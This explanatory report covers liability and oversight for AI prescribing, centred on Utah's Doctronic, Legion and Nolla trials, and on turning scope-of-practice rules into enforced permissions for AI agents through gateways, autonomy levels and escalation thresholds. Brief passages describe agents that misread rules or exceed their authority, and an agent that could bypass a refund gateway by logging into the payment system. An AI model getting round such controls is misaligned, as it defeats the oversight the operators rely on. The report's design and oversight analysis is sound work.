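Suppose an AI service prescribes diclofenac for a sore knee, misses the patient's kidney disease, and the patient ends up on dialysis. A liability brief published by the AMA on 29 October would divide responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. The developer would answer for the harm if the model had the kidney results and failed to account for them. The hospital would answer if it had never connected the service to its laboratory records. A doctor who saw a warning and approved the prescription anyway would answer for that decision.

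The AMA's division of liability is fair, but it may not be as clear to the patient as the AMA suggests. The patient doesn't know which of these things happened and might have to sue all three parties to find out. Contracts can also undo the division. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can require a hospital to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues, so that the hospital pays for the developer's mistake.

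The AMA also has an interest in how liability is assigned. Medical Economics quotes an earlier AMA commitment to advocate for limits on physicians' liability for AI. The brief is consistent with that commitment, since under it physicians are responsible only for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. This is reasonable for a physician who never saw the prescription, but less so if a physician who was supposed to check prescriptions could escape liability by saying there were too many, unless the hospital then had to pay for assigning so many.

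Under Bressman and colleagues' scheme, who pays depends on how the board had classified the prescription. The clinician and the hospital would pay if it was a supervised function, and the developer would pay if the board had allowed the service to treat knee pain on its own as a low-risk task. The same mistake could therefore have different defendants in two hospitals if one had required supervision and the other hadn't.

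Cicero's bill makes it simpler for the patient to know whom to sue, because the company owes the patient a professional duty, as a doctor would. The company must also carry malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000. The Cicero Institute argues that patients have no such recourse when a consumer app gives them bad advice. Under the bill, the patient could recover the full cost of dialysis and lost earnings. During the provisional period, though, the state would cap damages for pain and suffering unless the company had been grossly negligent, reckless or guilty of wilful misconduct. Patients of a fully autonomous service would learn before treatment that this cap might apply.

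The insurance could run out, because one software fault could injure more patients than a doctor is likely to injure before somebody notices. The bill gives the example of $1 million in cover per incident and $3 million in total, though the amount is supposed to reflect how many patients the service sees. If one fault harmed 300 people, $3 million would come to $10,000 each, which would not cover much long-term treatment, such as dialysis.

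Patients want more than money after an injury. Bihorac objects that a physician's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. A company can pay a fine or lose its licence, but software made the decision. Under the bill, each company must name a physician as medical director, but the role alone doesn't make that physician liable for the AI's decisions.

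Cicero can reply that a company has more money than a single clinician and more power to fix the problem. The fear of losing a licence also works on a company, at least if the licence is worth more than the cost of being careful. It can't work on the software as it does on a doctor. When a board suspends a system, it takes a product out of use and penalises the seller. On this point the company licence improves on the Indian arrangement, in which an officer who follows the ministry's instructions may personally break the law.

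It is harder to get an explanation from a company than a payment. To make explanations possible, the bill would require companies to keep a record of every version of their software for two years, so that an auditor can replay the logic behind a particular decision. But the requirement doesn't cover components the company can't access, and the bill's example is general-purpose language models from other firms. If the service relied on such a model to choose the diclofenac, the auditor might be unable to replay the step that harmed the patient.

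## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Utah already lets companies test AI prescribing on real patients, and it does so by suspending rules instead of issuing licences. Under a "regulatory mitigation agreement", the state promises not to enforce certain licensing rules against one company, for one product and a defined set of tasks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement initially lasts up to 12 months, and the Office can end it at any time. But *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Eric Bressman, one of the academics who want to license AI systems, believes Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human.

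Doctronic and Legion Health have agreements that let their AI renew existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health has one that lets its AI write first prescriptions for acne. In each trial, doctors first approve every prescription, then review prescriptions after they are issued, and finally review only a sample. These trials are the closest thing to a real test of whether an AI's authority can be safely expanded as evidence accumulates.

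### What each AI may prescribe

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of Doctronic's trial. Despite its title, it is the signed text. It allows the AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including amlodipine, enalapril and metformin, for 30, 60 or 90 days.

A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The AI checks it against Surescripts, a network with records of prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks whether the drug is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. One reason for passing on a case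 is complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds", but the escalation protocol doesn't specify those thresholds.

Legion's trial covers a narrower group of drugs, psychiatric maintenance medicines such as SSRI antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists signs, such as suicidal thoughts, that require immediate referral to a clinician. The 12-month agreement dates to mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

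Nolla's AI diagnoses acne from facial images and structured clinical data, then picks from treatments approved in advance for the trial. The company can offer only creams and similar skin treatments, not tablets, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews drugs, mostly for long-term conditions | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnoses mild to moderate acne and starts treatment |
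| Exclusions | New prescriptions, dose changes, controlled substances, injectables, short antibiotic courses | New prescriptions, dose changes, controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics | Oral drugs, under-18s, severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, organ impairment |
| Reasons to involve a clinician | Conflicting information, complexity, possible drug complications, a patient's or pharmacist's request | Suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects, pregnancy, patient's request | Any patient outside the limits above, patient's request |
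| Doctors approve beforehand | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Needed to move on | The Office's approval; no numerical agreement rate in the signed text | Over 98% agreement with doctors | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement to move on | 500 patients |
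| Final phase | Doctors review 5–10% each month | Monthly random sample | Sample |
| End date | 24 October 2026 unless extended | Mid-March 2027 | 5 October 2027 |

Accounts of the acne trial differ on how doctors oversee prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, one doctor approves each prescription in the first stage, and reviews are daily in the second. The Office's FAQ requires two independent doctors in the first stage and weekly reviews in the second. It also requires a good record across "hundreds of cases" before the trial leaves the first stage, although that stage covers only 100 patients.

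Doctronic's list of drugs has shrunk since the signing. The state removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat. However, the AI can gain more freedom to renew the remaining drugs before a doctor reviews the renewal. Making each drug group qualify separately is an improvement, because a regulator would learn little about how the AI handles antidepressants from 250 good renewals of blood pressure tablets.

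### What an agreement rate can miss

An AI could meet Legion's thresholds without catching any unsafe renewals. Legion can have at most four disagreements with doctors in the first 250 requests and at most nine in the next 1,000, but most renewals are probably easy. If doctors would turn down only one request in 200, an AI that approved everything would agree with them 99.5 per cent of the time, which would pass both tests.

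Other terms in the agreements partly deal with this. Doctronic must report agreement on approvals and denials separately, which would expose an AI that never denied anything. Nolla's AI must not miss any hard stop (a condition that should block the prescription). Even so, finding no serious errors in 100 patients would only show that the true rate of such errors is probably below about three in 100.

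### Whether a doctor is involved

On 6 July 2026, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Doctronic's AI was renewing prescriptions "without a doctor". The same day, Perrone reported that doctors were reviewing all of the AI's refill orders. In November, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) described Nolla more accurately. The patient doesn't visit a doctor, but in the first phase a doctor approves the prescription before the pharmacy gets it.

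Searches in early December 2026 found no official statement of which phase any of the trials had reached. The available evidence suggests the following:

- **Doctronic** was in its first phase in April and again in July, when the company expected to move on soon. Its agreement ran out on 24 October unless the Office extended it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* lists new trials and outside evaluators in October but no extension. The trial may have continued, with or without a change of phase, or it may have ended.
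- **Legion** is still within its term. There is no public sign that it has passed the first 250 requests.
- **Nolla** is probably still in its first stage, since it launched only in the autumn and has to apply to move on.

This is a strange thing to leave unpublished, because the phase determines whether a doctor checks a prescription before the patient takes the drug.

A doctor's name appears on every prescription in all phases. In the Doctronic agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The Office nevertheless tells patients in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". An injured patient can still sue, but a doctor whose name is on thousands of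 renewals has less reason to check them if the state won't discipline anyone for failing to.

Utah also can't suspend federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's trial raises the question of whether the company's software is a medical device that needed FDA review before the trial began. The Office says its agreements apply only to state rules and don't interfere with the FDA.

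### Results so far

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published the most detailed official results in a status update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, about three months after the January launch. By then, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and none was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

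The update does not report how many patients, renewals or disagreements there were. The absence of serious incidents might therefore cover 20 patients or 200, and it would mean very little if there were only 20. The company also supplied the risk analyses.

The other figures come from companies too:

- Before the trial, Doctronic compared its AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The main diagnosis matched in 81 per cent of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2 per cent, or 496 of the 500. The company's chief executive was an author of the study, which didn't test renewals.
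- Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's treatment recommendations in real cases, but the published figure comes without the number of cases.
- Searches found no published results for Legion.

An outside team also tested the security of Doctronic's system and found potential weaknesses that someone might exploit by deliberately misusing it. The Office concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised supply of controlled substances. The finding about hard stops is more relevant, because typical users aren't the main concern in a security test.

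The Office had no robust evidence of benefit at that point because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. It had heard praise for the service's 24-hour availability and support for several languages. The first phase can't show much about whether the service saves doctors time, which is the main promised benefit, because a doctor still has to approve every renewal.

### The medical board's objection

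On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend Doctronic's trial immediately. They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment, because the dose may need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions may have appeared. Patients who keep refilling without one could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

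The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI must assess each patient, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The Office kept the power to change or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks. The officials also reminded the board that its role is advisory.

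The doctors' approval is a good answer to the board's clinical argument in the first phase. But the agreement is meant to test whether that approval can stop, so the argument applies mainly to the later phases, for which the reply offered little beyond retrospective checks and sampling. The board has since gained some influence, and its AI working group now meets the Office regularly and comments on proposals for new trials.

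### Whether a renewal is simple

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded part of the board's case. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a full medical record may contain information that Surescripts often lacks, such as blood pressure readings, kidney tests, new diagnoses and a specialist's decision to stop a drug. The Office accepted that this information matters most in chronic illness, the focus of Doctronic's trial.

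Suppose the woman in India who takes 5 mg of amlodipine a day had asked Doctronic's AI for a renewal in the month when her blood pressure was 152 over 94. She hadn't missed a tablet, she felt well, and her bottle matched the pharmacy record. Her answers wouldn't have revealed the problem unless somebody had measured her blood pressure recently, and the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure it. An article in Drug Topics (2026) makes the same point about lisinopril, another blood pressure drug.

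A doctor reviewing her request would see the same answers and probably approve it too. The trial would then count the case as a success because the AI and the doctor agreed.

The renewal probably wouldn't hurt her, as 5 mg is better than nothing, and one of the Indian instructions has the officer continue the tablets while referring her. The harm would come from the missed referral, especially if she kept renewing, but Doctronic's agreement limits the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician in person or by telehealth. Diclofenac is more worrying because it is also on Doctronic's list, and the memo gives new kidney disease as an example of what patients may not mention.

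In the state's defence, ordinary care is often no better informed. According to the memo, doctors approve many refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill from their own records. By one estimate, about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some may run out of tablets. The Office admits the comparison is incomplete, since a pharmacist at least talks to the patient face to face.

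The Office considered making Doctronic obtain a patient's full record, or hold a free telehealth appointment, before any renewal. It recommended only that the company encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reasons of those who decline. It argued that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most. This argument is not entirely convincing, because metformin is on the list and, according to the memo, kidney tests are relevant to it.

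The Office proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, get only a 30-day supply at first, and see a doctor at about 90 days to have their kidney function checked. Any sign of bleeding would send the request to a doctor. The FAQ's list of changes to the contract includes the removal of flecainide but not these rules.

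### How the trials compare with the Indian rules

| | Community health officer in India | AI in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Starting long-term treatment | A doctor | A licensed clinician, in both renewal trials |
| Continuing it | The officer, on the doctor's plan, usually a month at a time | The AI, for up to 90 days in Doctronic's trial |
| Checking for changes | The officer measures, examines and asks | The AI asks questions and, in Doctronic's trial, checks pharmacy records |
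| Doctor behind the decision | Usually the medical officer who supervises the officer | A company doctor who may never have met the patient |
| Treating minor skin conditions | The officer, with doubtful legal cover for some drugs | Nolla's AI, for acne only |
| Basis for more independence | Training, staff and supplies | Agreement with doctors on past cases |

The renewal trials therefore resemble the officer's monthly refills, but without the examination. Utah's approach is better in one respect, because the state plans to collect evidence on each AI's decisions before loosening supervision. India posted officers to the centres before the first study of their clinical competence.

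The acne trial goes further than the renewal trials because the AI makes the diagnosis and starts the drug. The Office considers this the greater responsibility and supervises it more strictly. Yet it may be the safer task, because acne is visible in a photograph and the permitted treatments are low-risk, whereas a photograph can't show high blood pressure, which often causes no symptoms. Safety may depend more on whether the AI has the information it needs than on whether the prescription is new.

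A separate Utah project is closer to the Indian arrangement. It tests whether dental hygienists with an AI tool can make certain diagnoses without a dentist, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). A hygienist can look in the patient's mouth, so the AI doesn't have to rely on the patient's account.

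## Turning a scope of practice into permissions for an AI agent

Nothing physically stops a community health officer from giving diclofenac to a patient with kidney disease. The drug is on the shelf, so the patient's safety depends on the officer knowing the rule, remembering the diagnosis and caring about the result. With an AI agent, software can enforce the limit. If a company caps the customer refunds its agent can pay at $1,000, the software can reject a request for $2,000 whatever the agent has concluded about the case.

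An officer's scope is mostly a list of cases, which somebody has to recognise. A company can define an agent's permissions by tools, accounts and amounts, which a computer can check without understanding the case. (India has a crude version of this too, since an officer can't hand out a drug that the centre doesn't stock.)

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) explains that organisations can trust employees with a lot of discretion because access rights are only one of the restraints on them. Employees also have supervisors, professional obligations, and jobs and reputations to lose. Software can reproduce some of these restraints. For example, it can enforce separation of duties by requiring someone independent to approve a payment. But an agent has no career to protect, and a company can't assume the agent will notice an unusual case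 and hold back. Enforced limits therefore have to provide some of the restraint that conscience and self-interest provide in an employee.

### Limits that block the action

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a control of this kind, which became generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the control works outside the agent's code, so a compliance team can change a limit without modifying the agent. AWS explains in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that it separates the two because agents may misinterpret business rules or exceed their intended authority.

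AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* uses a refund tool as its example. Every request from the agent passes through a gateway, which checks it against the company's rules. One rule permits refunds of less than $1,000, so the gateway allows a request for $500 and denies one for $2,000. It denies anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. The gateway also logs each decision.

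A rule can limit which account may issue refunds as well as the amount. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user called John may process refunds, and only of "$500 or less". The code below it permits only amounts under 500, so John couldn't refund exactly $500. This is a trivial mistake, much like the one in the Indian documents, which define hypertension with "and" in one place and "or" in another. But software applies the mistake every time, whereas a nurse would probably use common sense about a borderline reading.

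A cap on each refund also doesn't stop an agent from issuing ten refunds of $900. AWS added rules about sequences of actions in August 2026. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a copy of AWS's announcement, explains that a rule can total an agent's spending in a session and block the next purchase once the budget runs out. Permissions can also narrow automatically when a person is no longer involved. In AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. This is close to a compulsory teleconsultation, because the sale can't happen until somebody approves it.

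According to InfoQ (2026), these rules are meaningless without a log of events that the company can trust. They also can't yet require an action, only forbid one, since AWS still listed rules about what must eventually happen as a future feature in August. A health officer who sees a blood pressure of 190 over 115 and does nothing has broken the rules for officers. A gateway wouldn't detect the equivalent failure in an agent, because there would be no request to block.

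The gateway also cannot determine whether a customer deserves a refund, because a $40 payment to a fraudster looks the same as a $40 payment to anyone else.

### Five levels by the user's role

Somebody still has to decide how much freedom an agent should get. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by how far their designers let them operate without the user. They illustrate the levels with one agent and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model and its tools stay the same throughout, and only the user's role changes:

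| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises documents | Control the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work | Take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for advice on the way | Pause it and request changes |
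| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approve, reject or supply a password |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Read the logs and switch it off |

A community health officer in India works at different levels of this scale in a single morning, treating a cold alone and then phoning a doctor about a rash. One level for a whole agent is therefore too coarse, and companies that use AI to write software don't seem to set one. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 and found that authority varied by task within a single organisation. At one company, AI wrote and reviewed much of the code, but people kept control of the overall design.

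A bigger difficulty for a refund agent is that Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request. In a shop, that would be the customer, who shouldn't approve their own refund. A health officer consults a doctor rather than the patient because the doctor has the knowledge and authority to decide. The five roles describe how involved a person is, but not whether that person is qualified.

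Feng and colleagues would attach the levels to "autonomy certificates". A certificate sets the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. Getting one would work like this:

1. The developer submits a working agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher.
2. An outside body runs its own private tests. This could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.
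3. If the agent passes, the body issues the certificate, which other developers and agents can read. Otherwise it asks for changes.
4. If the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, the certificate needs renewing, though a minor change could go through a quicker review.

The renewal rule is stricter than India's treatment of officers, who keep their six-month certificate when their duties change. But a certificate is weaker than a licence in that its issuer may be a private company with no power to stop anyone from using an uncertified agent. The company running a certified agent must also still block the tools that the certified level rules out.

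Feng and colleagues suggest first testing the agent alone against a pass mark. An agent that reaches the mark counts as level 5. If it falls short, a person helps a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals, until it passes. But an agent might need help either because its designers made it stop and ask or because it isn't very good. Both kinds of agent could end up at the same level, although only the one that stops and asks is safe to leave with an approver.

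Feng and colleagues report no trial of the certificates or the tests. They also leave open how to prevent users from approving everything without looking, and how an agent would identify consequential actions. Some evidence suggests that users find their role confusing. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

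### Capability first, then permission

Zheng and colleagues object that the five user roles come with no method for assessing an agent's abilities or the consequences of its mistakes. Their ExxonMobil framework grades capability and permission separately. Reviewers assess capability first, then use the company's existing risk questionnaires to decide whether the risk at a given permission level is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

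The permission levels have informal names that describe the human's part:

- **Hands on:** a person calls the agent for one task at a time.
- **Instructions on:** the agent recommends and a person acts.
- **Eyes on:** the agent acts, but a person approves its actions, or the company can reverse them or limit the damage.
- **Mind on:** people set goals and limits beforehand and don't approve each step.
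- **Mind off:** people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions within them.

Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the first three levels. They describe two systems in use at the company, each operating one level below what its capability would allow. The first is a data-engineering agent that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A bad repair can corrupt other data downstream, so a person approves the consequential repairs. The second helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

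The data-engineering agent also shows why a company should grade the whole system. It consists of several smaller agents, none of which rates above the third capability level. Chained together, they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, which puts the system at the fourth level. Comorbidity (two or more conditions in one patient) causes a similar problem in the Indian rules.

Enforcement at ExxonMobil is partly technical. The software passes the user's identity to each tool, limits how many times an agent can repeat a step, and keeps an audit record that can't be changed. The two systems show that a large company can use the framework, but Zheng and colleagues give no error rates. They also haven't yet examined whether different reviewers would assign the same level to the same agent, which matters because the framework relies heavily on their judgement.

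### Authority that depends on current evidence

An unchanged agent can become less trustworthy when conditions change. If a company tests a trading agent in calm markets and the market then turns chaotic, the test results are still genuine but no longer cover the conditions the agent is trading in. Shajari separates evidence that is *valid* from evidence that is *applicable* to present conditions, and proposes software that recalculates an agent's authority when either changes. The woman on amlodipine had a similar problem when protein turned up in her urine, because her doctor's plan was still authentic but was meant for somebody with hypertension alone.

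Under this proposal, the agent's owner sets a ceiling that the software can never exceed. The software determines which claims about the agent the current evidence supports. A policy written by people turns those claims into limits, which a gateway enforces.

Shajari built a prototype for a trading agent with a simulated broker. The owner capped orders at $30,000, and the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market entered conditions the agent hadn't been tested in, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. It regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal.

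A more tolerant policy, applied to the same evidence, cut the limit only to $5,000 and let live trading continue. So the limit depends on both the evidence and how much risk somebody chooses to accept.

The prototype also checks for outdated approvals, a safeguard that an officer who never receives the specialist's note doesn't have. Each approval records the version number of the agent's authority at the time. In one test, the agent's authority shrank after an order was approved but before it went through, and the gateway rejected the order because the version numbers no longer matched.

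These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but they can't show that $1,000 is a safe limit in an unusual market. The mechanism also fails if nobody has specified that a particular change matters. Shajari tested only trading and claims no general guarantee against harmful behaviour.

| | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Shajari |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | How much the agent involves its user | Capability, then permission | Authority justified by current evidence |
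| Who sets the level | The developer; an outside body certifies it | The company's risk reviewers | The owner sets a ceiling; software applies a policy below it |
| Enforcement | None built into the certificate | Human approval, access controls and audit records | A gateway that rejects excessive or outdated requests |
| Testing | None reported | Two systems in use, without error rates | A prototype with a simulated broker |

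### What governments ask for

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), comes closest to these schemes. It separates the actions an agent may take from its freedom to decide when and how to take them. It also sets out four levels of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues. At the strictest level, a person approves every step. At the second, a person approves significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest, people may audit the agent's actions afterwards.

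IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually. It also advises that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The same principle stops an Indian health department from authorising officers to prescribe. IMDA warns that an agent that can operate a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them. This matters for refund caps, because such an agent could bypass the gateway altogether if it could log in to the shop's payment system.

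Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that a May 2026 update distinguishes rules built into the software from instructions in a prompt. The update also suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. This easy check is useful because an approver who answers within two seconds and never refuses probably isn't reading the requests.

The same month, China's cyberspace, economic planning and industry regulators issued joint guidelines on agents (Caixin Global, 2026). China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises their three tiers: decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. The division is similar to India's, except that the person with authority over the agent is its user, who may know less than the agent does about the decision.

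The guidelines also set stricter rules for riskier sectors. High-risk fields such as healthcare face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields regulate themselves, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. A refund agent would presumably count as low-risk.

The guidelines' legal force is unclear. *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* (Nair, 2026) describes them as binding from 15 July, but other accounts treat them as a policy document. Nair also reports that, as of 6 July, the US Congressional Research Service knew of no federal guidance specifically on agents.

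### A refund agent under the Indian rules

Suppose an online shop sells household goods and runs an agent that can read orders, message customers and pay refunds. The Indian rules suggest five tiers for it. The amounts in these tiers are only illustrations, and a real shop would base them on its own losses.

| Tier | What the officer does | What the refund agent does | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
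| Acts alone | Treats a cold | Refunds a returned item worth up to $100, within 30 days of delivery | Price, dates, and the warehouse's scan of the returned item |
| Continues a plan a human approved | Refills blood pressure tablets | Pays a $40 credit each month while the customer waits for a spare part, for up to three months | The approval, its end date, and whether the part has arrived |
| Asks first | Phones the doctor about a rash | Refunds a return worth over $100 and up to $500, one made after 31 to 60 days, or a customer's third in 90 days | A staff member's approval of that order and amount within the past hour |
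| Hands over | Refers a patient with complications | Passes on returns worth over $500 or made after 60 days, and any case with an injury, suspected fraud or a disputed card payment | Price and date, or a flag that locks refunds on the order |
| Never acts | Never raises a dose | Never pays into a different account, changes its own limits or approves its own request | Nothing to check, since the agent has no tool or login for these |

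If no row permits a payment, the software blocks it and a person takes the case. If more than one row applies, the software follows the strictest. India's blood pressure table has no rule for choosing between rows when more than one applies.

The $40 credit is smaller than a refund the agent can issue without approval, but it isn't tied to a returned item, so a person must approve the plan first. The agent then checks each month that the customer is still waiting, much as the officer checks blood pressure before a refill.

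Suppose a customer returns an $80 lamp after a week because it flickers. The warehouse scans the lamp and the agent refunds the customer. If the lamp cost $180, the agent first sends a staff member a short request with the order, the reason and the amount. Once the staff member approves, the agent issues the refund and tells the customer. If the staff member approves only $150, a $180 refund fails.

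Now suppose the $80 lamp gave the customer an electric shock. The agent should hand the case over, because the shop may have to warn other buyers. But the gateway would allow the refund, because the return is small and valid. The shop still depends on the agent to recognise that the case should be handed over, just as the Indian rules depend on the officer.

The shop could reduce that dependence by asking every customer on the returns form whether the product hurt anyone, and sending the answer straight to the refund software, bypassing the agent. Like the Indian rule about different readings in the two arms, this check would need no judgement. It would still miss a customer who leaves the box blank and mentions "a nasty jolt" in the comments. The next section covers how an agent might recognise such cases.

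A disputed card payment complicates a shop's return as comorbidity complicates a patient's treatment. A $60 return is simple on its own, and so is a dispute, in which the customer asks the bank to reverse the charge. If both happen on the same order, the customer could get the money twice.

Some of these checks also need information from outside the current conversation. AWS's spending totals cover only one session, so the number of earlier returns has to come from the shop's own records. A cap on the total that all copies of the agent pay out needs another control, which a later section covers.

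### What carries over and what doesn't

Explicit lists carry over to AI agents, and work better in software than on paper. A health officer has to guess what to do about a case the referral list doesn't mention, whereas a gateway can block any action that isn't listed. This will sometimes stop a legitimate refund.

Narrowing the scope where less support is available also carries over. An Indian centre should offer fewer services if the officer has no doctor to call. The shop could likewise lower the agent's own refund limit from $100 to $50 overnight, when no staff are there to deal with problems, and leave larger refunds until morning. Bosch and colleagues similarly propose that an agent's authority should match the checks and oversight around it, because too much authority creates risk and too little creates needless friction. They derived this principle from their interviews and leave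 others to test it.

The shop's staff should also report back to the agent after each handover, recording what they decided and why, as the Indian doctor does in the note to the officer. Otherwise, the agent might refund an order that a colleague has already settled. AWS's rules couldn't yet require something to happen, so the shop could instead prohibit refunds on the order until somebody records the outcome.

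A general duty of care doesn't carry over into an agent's permissions. An officer who may give diclofenac for a sore knee is still expected to hold back if something seems wrong. The shop can put the same instruction in its agent's prompt, and a good model may well comply most of the time, but no gateway can check whether the agent has been careful enough. The duty stays with the company, which has to look for harm caused by refunds the agent was permitted to make.

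A health officer's local knowledge also doesn't carry over to an AI agent. An officer serves the same 5,000 people and may know that a patient skips her tablets when money is short. The agent has a customer's full order history, which is probably more complete than anyone's memory but contains only what somebody recorded. A shopkeeper might know that a regular customer is returning things because she is clearing out a house after a death in the family. The agent would have only the record of a third return in 90 days and would ask for approval, and the staff member who gets the request may not know the reason either.

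## When an AI agent should hand a case to a human

If a customer gets an electric shock from a lamp and mentions it only in the comments on a returns form, the shop needs its refund agent to notice and a person to take over. It is relying on the second premise, that the provider can tell which cases fall outside its scope, and the third, that someone has the time and skill to take the case.

### Three reasons to escalate

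An agent can escalate a case because it is on a list, because the agent is unsure, or because a mistake would do a lot of harm. Indian community health officers escalate for all three reasons. They refer a patient with blood pressure above 180 over 110 because that reading is on the list, phone the doctor about a rash they don't recognise, and send a woman with a high-risk pregnancy to hospital even if she feels well.

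*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the reasons for handing off a case into one rule. The agent stops and asks a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the action would cost more than the agent may spend on its own. It also hands over tasks outside its scope.

A list of cases to hand over misses the ones nobody thought of, and a trigger based on the agent's uncertainty misses its confident mistakes. A limit based on harm catches those mistakes, but it also sends humans many easy cases, since most $400 refunds are no harder than $40 ones. Software can check a list or an amount without trusting the agent, but to measure uncertainty, the shop has to rely on an estimate from the agent or another model.

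### What a question is worth

Asking a human costs something, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when it should. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and C the cost of a review. If the agent acts, the expected loss is p × L. If it escalates, the shop pays C whatever happens. The agent should therefore escalate when

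p × L > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ L.

Suppose ten minutes of staff review costs $4 and a wrong refund loses the shop $200. The agent should hand the case to a human if the chance of error is more than 4 ÷ 200, or 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, the expected loss is $2, which is less than the cost of a review, so the agent should pay the refund. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is $10, so it should ask for a review.

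| Loss if the agent is wrong | Chance of error at which a $4 review pays for itself |
|---|---|
| $40 | 10% |
| $100 | 4% |
| $200 | 2% |
| $500 | 0.8% |
| $50,000 (an injury claim, for example) | 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500 |

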